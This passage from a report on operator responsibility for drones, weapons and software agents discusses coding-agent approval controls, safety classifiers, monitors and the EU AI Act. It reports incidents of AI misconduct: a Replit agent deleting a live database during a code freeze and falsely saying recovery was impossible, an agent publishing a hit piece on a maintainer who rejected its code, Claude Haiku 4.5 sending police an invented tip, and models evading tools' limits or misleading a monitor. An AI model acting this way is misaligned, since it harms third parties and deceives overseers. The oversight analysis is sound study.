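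In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on priority and on the broadcasting devices, but not on the supervisor and coordinator roles, which suggests that it had fewer doubts about those roles. Congress had given the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA missed the deadline, and that on 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Until the FAA publishes the rule, companies still need Part 107 pilots or special permission.

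### The EU keeps the pilot

European Union law distinguishes a drone's operator from its remote pilot. Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, defines a *UAS operator* as any legal or natural person "operating or intending to operate" one or more unmanned aircraft systems. A hobbyist flying their own drone is both operator and remote pilot. If a surveying firm sends an employee to photograph a roof with a drone, the firm is the operator and the employee is the remote pilot.

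For flights risky enough to need official authorisation, the operator must set up safe procedures and designate a remote pilot for each flight. The pilot must be competent and sober, check the conditions beforehand and avoid collisions. So if a pilot who hasn't slept all night flies into a chimney, an investigator can ask separately whether the pilot should have refused to fly and whether the operator's procedures allowed for rest.

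Under the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, a person who isn't steering still counts as the remote pilot of an automatic flight if they monitor its course and can change it at any time. A Part 108 flight coordinator who can redirect a drone would probably meet this definition, so the same employee could be a pilot in the EU but not in the United States.

Regulation 2019/947 defines an *autonomous operation* as one in which the drone operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that flies its whole route on software isn't autonomous in this sense if the pilot can redirect it. Under guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, losing the radio link during a flight doesn't make the flight autonomous either.

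When an operation really is autonomous, the operator doesn't have to designate a pilot. Instead, it must make sure that someone or something in its procedures covers the pilot's tasks in every phase of the flight. This is a good rule, because tasks such as checking the weather are still necessary when there is no pilot.

The definition has a familiar weakness because it depends on the word "able". Applied to software, it would arguably mean that the overnight coding run was not autonomous, because the sleeping developer had a cancel button on their phone.

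### Weapons that need no further input

The US Department of Defense uses "autonomous" differently in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do after switching them on. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

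A weapon can therefore count as autonomous even when a person can intervene, while a civilian drone flight in the EU can't. A drone that chose its own targets while a soldier watched with a stop button would be autonomous under the directive. If the soldier could also redirect it, its flight would not be autonomous under the EU's definition, although that definition doesn't apply to military aircraft.

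The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. This definition is not very helpful, but the duties don't depend on it alone. People who authorise the use of these weapons, direct their use or operate them must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded area and someone else activates it, both have these duties, and the person who activates it can't rely entirely on the commander's order.

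## Approving and interrupting coding agents

A coding agent's maker sets the defaults for how much it may do without a person, and users often change them. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, still asked its user to approve every file change and command by default, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). By late November, a second AI model was doing most of that reviewing in new sessions.

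### The controls and their defaults

A person using a coding agent has several ways to control it:

- *Permission prompts.* The agent shows a command, such as one that deletes a database table, and waits for the person to approve or refuse it.
- *Rules.* The person or their employer lists commands that the agent may always run, must ask about or may never run. A *sandbox* limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach.
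- *Automatic approval.* The agent goes ahead without asking the person. Either nothing checks its actions, or a second model (the "classifier" in Claude Code) approves or blocks them.
- *Interruption.* The person stops the agent in the middle of its work, often to correct it.
- *Logs and undo.* The person can read what the agent did and reverse its edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project's files. Version control can't unsend an email or restore another company's records.

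The defaults below come from Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026 and, for the coding agent Codex, from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews riskier actions | The classifier, in new interactive sessions | The user |
| What needs no review | Reading files and most edits in the project folder | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder |
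| Network access | The classifier allows read-only web requests and judges the rest | Off, so the agent has to ask |
| Work that would be hard to recover | The classifier blocks commands that would discard unsaved changes | OpenAI recommends read-only access in folders without version control |

With Codex's defaults, the overnight agent would have needed approval to reach the outside database, and its request would have waited until morning. Claude Code's classifier should block actions aimed at systems it doesn't recognise. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to requiring the person's approval. In its newest versions, unattended runs block any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged that approval in advance. The developer's firm had chosen the opposite setting.

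An employer can also limit what its employees' agents do. OpenAI requires its own staff's Codex sessions to stay in a sandbox and to get approval for unfamiliar internet addresses. Codex does not export detailed logs by default. After an accident, a firm could use those logs to check whether a person or a setting approved an action, so it should turn on the export beforehand.

A user can also type an instruction such as "don't deploy until I've looked". Claude Code's classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment, but it relies on rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends setting a rule instead for any restriction that must hold.

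### How people used the controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and they used samples of 500,000 for some questions. They also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns versus 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

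The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval for an action in only 11%.

The study suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The study therefore advises against laws requiring a person to approve every action, because it considers "being in a position to intervene when it matters" more important.

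This reading is plausible, but the figures don't show that the people who approved automatically were the same people who interrupted. Some users could have been watching closely while others had stopped watching. The paper also acknowledges that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

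People also interrupt mostly to get better work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A person who interrupts because the agent misunderstood a file format is paying attention, but may still miss a command that would damage someone else's data.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Newer figures suggest that approval by hand is a much weaker check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean that they see very few prompts they have any reason to refuse.

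*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a separate reviewing agent handled them and refused seven. A person reviewing them instead would have read about 100 requests for every one that the agent refused.

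To test how well people do this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

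Testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 and missed 110. The classifier alone would have stopped 937, so human review would have added very little.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic was also testing a feature it was about to make the default. In real use, it also found a gap among sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

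These weaknesses probably aren't enough to reverse a result of 89% against 13.6%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. He also doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from following a software package's normal-looking instructions to download a second, malicious package.

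People also find ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". That permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or contact other computers. So without automatic review, commands would often run with no review at all.

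### What the scientists had to check

A person can refuse a bad action only if they can recognise it. Passi and Singh studied this in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary research tasks. They conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- *Knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
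- *Observation* of what it is doing, in a form the person can interpret.
- *Control* over its behaviour, for example through limits on its tools and data.
- *Intervention* in time to prevent or repair a failure.

Intervention depends on the other three, but they found that the makers of these agents concentrate on intervention. Adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than building a usable account of what the agent has done.

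Checking an agent's result afterwards may not be enough. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and would have passed. The team found the mistake only by reviewing how the agent had reached the answer. Similarly, a developer who checks only that a data import works could miss that the agent used a password it should never have used.

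But reviewing the steps takes time. In another study that Passi and Singh discuss, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about US presidents' birthplaces. The messages total 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

A well-chosen display can make checking much faster. In another task, an agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't move in opposition, the data were wrong. But if the agent confused a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label would shift by a frame and the plot would still look plausible.

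Passi and Singh present this as a case of real-time monitoring, although the team didn't watch its agents continuously. The case is better evidence of what a supervisor needs to see than of how well people supervise a running agent.

"Steering" here means the guidance and limits that a person sets before a run. One team debated how much of the scientific method to put in its agent's instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. The team also worried that by writing detailed instructions it would be doing the scientific thinking for the agent. In ordinary use, steering is difficult because a person has to foresee what might go wrong, and few developers would think to tell an agent not to log in with passwords it happens to find.

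The fieldwork covers one laboratory and a set of test tasks, so it can't show how common these failures are. But it explains why adding an "approve" button may achieve little unless the person also has the time and information to use it. Passi and Singh want organisations to give supervisors both, as well as the authority to halt an agent or revoke its passwords.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. By SaaStr's account, he told the agent to make no changes during a "code freeze" and warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

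The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The agent also said that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. This explanation deserves little weight because, as Passi and Singh warn, an agent's account of its own behaviour can be wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

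Lemkin had some warning. Gizmodo reports that the agent had already created a fake algorithm to make the app look functional, and on the seventh day wrote that it had done something he had explicitly told it not to do. He could have stopped using the agent then or removed the real records from the project. He could also undo its changes, because Replit's quick-start guide, as The Stack points out, already described how to return an app, including its database, to an earlier state.

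But Lemkin hadn't realised that the test and live versions of his app shared one database, and he had no way to enforce the freeze. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog that reproduces a press account, says he returned to the project and found the data gone. If so, he wasn't watching when the agent deleted it and had no chance to interrupt. Lemkin didn't publish all his instructions, so outsiders can't reconstruct exactly what happened.

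Only Replit could separate the databases for all its customers, block its agent from the live ones or build a freeze that the agent couldn't ignore. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version when a person publishes the app. Before that, Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the person test them on a copy. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that customers can also restore live data to an earlier moment, up to seven days back on the Core plan.

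Lemkin was the operator under the engagement test, and probably under the supervision test too, since nobody else was supervising the agent. He owed the people in his database some care, such as keeping his own backup before experimenting with their details. The Stack suggests that he should have read the manual. This is a fair criticism of his belief that the data were lost, but a less fair one of the deletion, because reading the manual would not have given him an enforceable freeze. Replit was mainly responsible for the deletion, which it could have prevented, and it soon took steps to prevent similar ones.

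### When "approve" means something

Approving an action is supervision only if the person has a reasonable chance of noticing when the action is bad. Suppose the overnight agent had asked permission at 3 am to overwrite the customer records, and the developer had woken up. The prompt might have shown the command and the database's address, but not who owned the database. To find out, the developer might have needed ten minutes and a call to the colleague who left the password. If they had clicked "approve" after three seconds, they would nominally have been an "approver" on Feng and colleagues' scale, but they would have authorised the action without checking it.

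The number of prompts also affects whether one person can supervise a run. If each of the run's 400 actions had needed two minutes of checking, the developer would have needed more than 13 hours to supervise eight hours of work. If only 7.2% had needed approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the developer would have had about 29 requests and an hour of checking. One person could do that during a working day, but a developer who slept through the run could not.

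Replit's publishing step is a better kind of approval, because it warns the person about possible data loss and gives them a copy to test the change on. Reviewing a plan may also be worthwhile. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual commands, though many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger.

Automatic approval is more careful than manual approval when a person would otherwise click through a long series of prompts, provided that a tested system reviews the actions and a sandbox or firm rules limit the damage. The person can then focus on the plan, the limits and the few actions that affect outsiders. Turning off every check to avoid interruptions is not careful, even if the last thirty runs went well.

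Some decisions should still go to a person. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A classifier may also lack facts that a person could find. When Claude Code sends a request to its classifier, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so that hostile text can't manipulate the classifier directly. This protection is sensible, but it could also hide from the classifier a note in a file saying that a database belongs to a customer.

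Another drawback of Claude Code's automatic mode is that it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight. The overnight agent was right to ask whose database it had found, and a setting that discourages such questions could remove the only warning a person gets. According to Anthropic, the agent still asks when the user's instructions explicitly rely on it to do so. Anyone leaving it to run overnight should therefore tell it to ask before touching anything outside the project, and add a rule that blocks such actions in case the instruction is lost.

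## Software agents left to run: an attack on a programmer and a false police tip

A developer who leaves an agent running overnight has probably considered what it might do to their own project, but may overlook what it might do to strangers. In February 2026, an anonymous hobbyist's agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In July, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. The hobbyist and Anthropic each say that nobody on their side approved the action beforehand. The hobbyist soon heard about the trouble but left the agent running. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip.

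### A rejected change to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. This includes reviewing *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code. In February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an agent using the name MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model work continuously with its own tools and accounts. Shambaugh closed the request.

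The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his site The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity.

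The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and withdrew the article. The hobbyist had no part in that, but it shows how quickly other people and programs can add to false claims about someone once they are public, which is a good reason to remove such claims early.

### What the hobbyist admitted

The person behind the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The following account of the agent's instructions and supervision relies on that person's statement, which Shambaugh considers unverifiable.

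The hobbyist called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. They also told it to schedule its own reminders for almost everything, so a person rarely had to start a task. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the hobbyist's personal data. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

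Its standing instructions, in a file called SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to "champion free speech" and not to "stand down" when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file banned obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, and added that "everything else is fair game". The last line invited the agent to rewrite the file as it learned who it was.

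The hobbyist says they don't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared in the file. They suspect the agent picked them up on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The file included an instruction to inform the user of any changes, so either the agent didn't do so or the hobbyist missed the message.

The hobbyist supervised the agent only lightly, with what they describe as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They had also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. This made a public blog their main way of watching the agent, and anyone could read a post before they did.

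The operator says they didn't order the attack or read it before publication. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is probably missing, since denials come immediately before and after it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied that it should "act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

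### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack by itself, a 20% chance that the hobbyist ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

His best evidence for the first possibility is that the agent researched him and produced posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have by hand. The hobbyist's statement also has spelling mistakes and differs in style from the posts, even in the shape of its apostrophes, which suggests a different author. But the hobbyist could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and outsiders have no logs beyond its activity on GitHub. 404 Media has a more general reason for doubt, since much of the activity on Moltbook clearly came from people pretending to be AI.

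The odds seem about right. They matter for deciding who wrote the attack, but on any of the three accounts, a person knew the attack was online and could have taken it down.

Logs might have settled the question, but the hobbyist deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). If the statement is true, they may have destroyed the best evidence in their own favour. Shambaugh had asked them to shut the agent down, which they could have done without erasing it, and he had also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that a public record would survive.

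### A tip about a murder

Anthropic's case came from an automated test. The company had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One of the pages described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police.

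The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit it from sending forms. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026.

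The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found no sign of a breach but objected to an AI system presenting invented information as though from someone who knew about a homicide. They reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

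Bot Mutiny and Fortune name the model and the company but no employee. Somebody at Anthropic presumably set up the test, but that person's name would add little. Anthropic is plainly the operator under the organisation test, because it chose the task, owned the model and decided how to monitor it.

### Seventy-two days

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, during a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The company therefore found the tip by searching old records, after no one had acted on any alarm from the test itself.

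The number of records is part of the explanation. In a separate search for more serious incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and it finds what its designers thought to look for, so a search for break-ins could miss a polite message in a web form.

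Automated monitors can also be misled. In one of the serious incidents, a Claude model attacked real systems while writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning, and it missed this case because it treated the model's claim as true.

By the end of August, the company had a live monitor that could block an action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the monitor's triggers as attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and unexpected internet access. Even if the monitor had been running in July, it might not have caught the tip, because this model was supposed to have internet access.

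Anthropic published its findings on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw, got around limits on a tool or accessed data they were not entitled to. Some of these cases involved US government websites. The company judged that all the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

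It made several changes:

- It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works.
- It moved some tests offline and dropped others.
- It began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.
- It built a tool to block such actions, and started modifying its training.

The new tool blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested it. This is weak evidence that it will block new cases, because Anthropic already knew about the ones it tested. Cutting off the model's internet access is a much stronger measure, because it prevents the model from sending anything to a police website.

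### A hobbyist and a laboratory at four moments

| Moment | The hobbyist, by their own account | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Isolated the agent from their own data, told it to blog often and left it free to rewrite its instructions | Banned five kinds of action on real websites, but not sending forms |
| While it ran | Read its blog and sent very short replies | Did not notice the tip |
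| Intervening | Told it to "act more professional" | Had no chance to, because the tip was long sent |
| After harm | Left it running for six days, came forward anonymously and deleted the server | Told the police within ten days of finding the tip, published a report and cut off internet access for internal tests |

As a precaution, the hobbyist ran the agent on an isolated machine. This kept the agent away from their private data but did not protect the people it might write about. Anthropic's list of banned actions did protect outsiders, and one more item on it would have prevented the tip.

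Someone who doesn't watch an agent live still has *a duty to notice*: they should arrange to find out about harm soon enough to limit it. How soon depends on what the agent can do. If a person reads their agent's blog once a day, a harmful post will be online for 12 hours on average before they see it. That delay is tolerable for notes about bug fixes but not for posts about named people. The hobbyist could have had the agent save its posts as drafts and spent a few minutes a day reviewing them. Anthropic could have had someone look each morning through a list of every form its model sent, which would have been far shorter than the full transcripts.

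Noticing a problem helps only if the operator then stops the agent, so operators also have a duty to stop it. The hobbyist met the duty to notice, perhaps by luck, because the agent itself reported the reaction. Their reply was an intervention of a sort, but it left the agent running and the post up. The experiment had no customers and no deadline, so pausing it would have done almost no harm. They should have switched the agent off and removed the post before trying to work out what had happened.

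The *duty to report* means telling the people affected what happened and whom they can contact, in time for them to act. The hobbyist told Shambaugh a lot but left him nobody to hold to account. Anthropic identified itself, though nobody would otherwise have connected the company with the tip. It deserves credit for that, because laboratories will disclose less if they are punished only for what they admit. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, was encouraged by the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification.

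Anthropic was still slow to tell the police. They say it told them on 7 October, nine days after it found the tip. Anthropic says it did so on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. But the police could have disregarded the false tip without that review if Anthropic had phoned them on 28 September with the date and time of the submission. California gives robotaxi companies 72 hours to pass on a notice about an illegal U-turn, and a false statement in a murder case seems at least as urgent.

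### "I did not tell it to do that"

Both operators could say this truthfully, if the hobbyist's statement is accurate. It is a reasonable defence when nobody in the operator's position could have expected anything of the kind. For example, a person who asks an agent to book a restaurant can hardly be blamed if it emails the restaurant's bank. But operators are to blame, even if they didn't foresee the exact act, when they should have expected that general kind of harm and could have prevented it without much trouble.

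The hobbyist's agent submitted code to strangers, and maintainers reject code from strangers every day. It had a blog and instructions to hold its ground and speak freely, and its owner had told it not to ask before responding. Someone who thought about this for ten minutes should have predicted a rude public argument, though perhaps not a 1,100-word attack on a named volunteer.

The best objection is that the instructions were mild. Theahura, another blogger whom The Shamblog quotes, calls them "a very tame configuration" that says nothing about being malicious. Shambaugh agrees that they are unremarkable and finds no sign of the usual tricks for making a model misbehave. If so, the hobbyist had little reason to expect an attack from the wording alone. But an agent that can turn nasty on mild instructions needs closer supervision before it is allowed to publish, so the objection is a better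 defense of the hobbyist's wording than of their decision not to read what the agent wrote.

The hobbyist's defence, "I did not tell it to do that", is not much stronger if the agent wrote the most combative lines itself, because the hobbyist had left in place an invitation to rewrite the file and then didn't keep track of the changes. In any case, the defence no longer works once the operator knows what the agent has done. The hobbyist knew from the moment the agent reported the reaction, and the defence doesn't explain why the agent was still running on the sixth day.

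The defence is weaker at the start for Anthropic, because it had told the model to perform tasks on webpages, and filling in a form is one of the most common. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description because, by Anthropic's provisional account, the model was apparently only producing example content, which was its job.

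Choosing pages at random made a bad result even more likely. If one page in 10,000 had a form that could be misused to hurt somebody, a test covering 50,000 random pages would include about five such pages, and no employee would have looked at them first. The list of banned actions shows that Anthropic had thought about the harm its model could do on real sites. Anthropic could have let the model read live pages without sending anything, or had it practise on copies.

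Anthropic published its first report on Claude breaking into real systems during tests on 30 July, 12 days after the tip, so in fairness it may not have known in mid-July how badly its tests could go wrong. But those findings gave it a reason to check its other internet tests quickly, and it took another 60 days to find the tip.

A laboratory should also have to foresee more than a hobbyist. Anthropic built the model, has staff who study its failures and runs it on a far larger scale. The hobbyist had one agent and could have quickly read everything it published. The hobbyist's duty was smaller but much easier to perform, so failing to perform it is harder to excuse. Anthropic made the more foreseeable mistake beforehand but behaved much better once it knew.

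### Identifiers for agents

Neither Shambaugh nor the Philadelphia police could tell who was responsible for what they received. Shambaugh found clues to the hobbyist's location and background but has not made a name public. The companies that supplied the server and the models presumably had payment details, but an ordinary victim can't demand them. GitHub's terms make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for its actions, but that does little to help a victim who can't identify that person.

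As a remedy, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of a system carry an identifier. People dealing with the instance could use its identifier to look up relevant information, such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues compare this with aircraft, where an identifier picks out an individual Boeing 747 as well as the model. They consider identifiers most warranted when a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or, as both agents here did, contacting real people.

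Attaching the identifier to the instance rather than the model is the right choice. The hobbyist's agent used models from several companies, so an identifier issued by any one company would have covered only part of its work. An identifier attached to the agent's account or server would have stayed the same whichever model it used.

With such a label, Shambaugh could have complained to the hobbyist on the first day. The police site could have rejected the tip as a message from a test, or the police could have phoned Anthropic in July instead of hearing from Anthropic in October.

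The main objection is privacy. People have good reasons to publish or write software under a false name, and some live under governments that would punish them for it. A register of who runs which agent would reveal much of what they are working on, and thieves or officials could misuse it. Even an operator who has done wrong may need protection from an angry crowd. Shambaugh kept his clues to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

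This is a serious objection to displaying names, but an identifier can lead to a person without naming them in public. Many American drones already broadcast a code that anyone nearby can pick up but only the authorities can match to the owner. An agent's code could come with an address that forwards complaints to its operator, and whoever keeps the register would release the operator's name only under set conditions, such as a court order. Shambaugh mainly needed someone to take the post down, and a working address would have been as useful for that as a name.

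Somebody would still have to keep the register, which would give them considerable power. Chan and colleagues discuss this risk, along with privacy, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, also from 2024. Several competing registers would limit the damage from a leak or abuse at any one of them, but would make a code harder to trace.

Identifiers also won't stop operators who are determined to hide, because a malicious operator can leave the code off or copy someone else's. Websites could refuse agents that carry no code, but an agent can pass for a human, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the police form, apparently without trying to. Identifiers would work best on careless operators with no particular wish to hide, such as Anthropic. The hobbyist may have been another at the start, but after six days of silence and an unsigned statement, it is hard to be sure they would have answered a complaint.

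## What the law asks of people who deploy software agents

An identifier might have told Scott Shambaugh who ran the agent that attacked him, but he could have forced that person to pay or take the post down only if they had broken a law. Few laws are written specifically for people who run software agents. The European Union's AI Act covers some of these people, though its most demanding rules don't apply yet. Their other duties come mainly from contract law and from negligence law, which makes careless people pay for the harm they cause.

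### Six kinds of operator

The AI Act defines an "operator" as a "provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor", according to *Article 3* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. An importer is therefore an operator even if it has never switched a system on. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this broad category allows common rules for all operators, and that each kind also has its own obligations. Knowing only that a company is an operator therefore tells you very little about what it must do.

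The two kinds of operator that matter most for agents are providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. In the overnight coding run, the company that makes the agent is the provider, and the developer's employer is the deployer because its staff use the agent under its authority. The developer and the night engineer are not operators, because they are employees. A freelancer who ran the same agent for a client would be a deployer.

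This is close to the organisation test, except that it depends on authority over the agent's use, not ownership. But the Act is inconsistent. Under one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), systems should be "responsive to the human operator", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the operator there is plainly a person at a screen.

### Overseeing a high-risk agent

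Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. An agent that repairs a data import would not normally be high-risk, but one that the same firm runs overnight to sort job applications could be.

The agent's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

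- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The last item deals sensibly with the danger of stopping an agent halfway through a database change. The second item is weaker, because people who know they over-rely on machines may still do it. The testers in Anthropic's study who let dangerous commands through would probably have benefited more from fewer prompts than from a warning.

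Article 14 requires a specific number of people for only one use, identifying somebody remotely from their face or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. For other systems, the Act does not specify how many agents one person may oversee.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must appoint suitable people to oversee the agent, support them, and follow the provider's instructions. It must monitor the agent and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent's use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell its workers before using the agent at the workplace, and tell applicants that the agent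 is helping to decide about them.

None of this clearly requires anyone to be awake at 3 am. If the provider's instructions call for somebody to be reachable throughout a run, the firm has to arrange it. Otherwise, the firm could argue that a trained employee need only review the night's decisions before any rejections go out. A provider that writes lax instructions can therefore weaken its customers' duties. Waiting until then to review the decisions seems reasonable for job applications, because the applicants come to no harm until the firm sends its answers, but it would be far too late for an agent with access to live databases.
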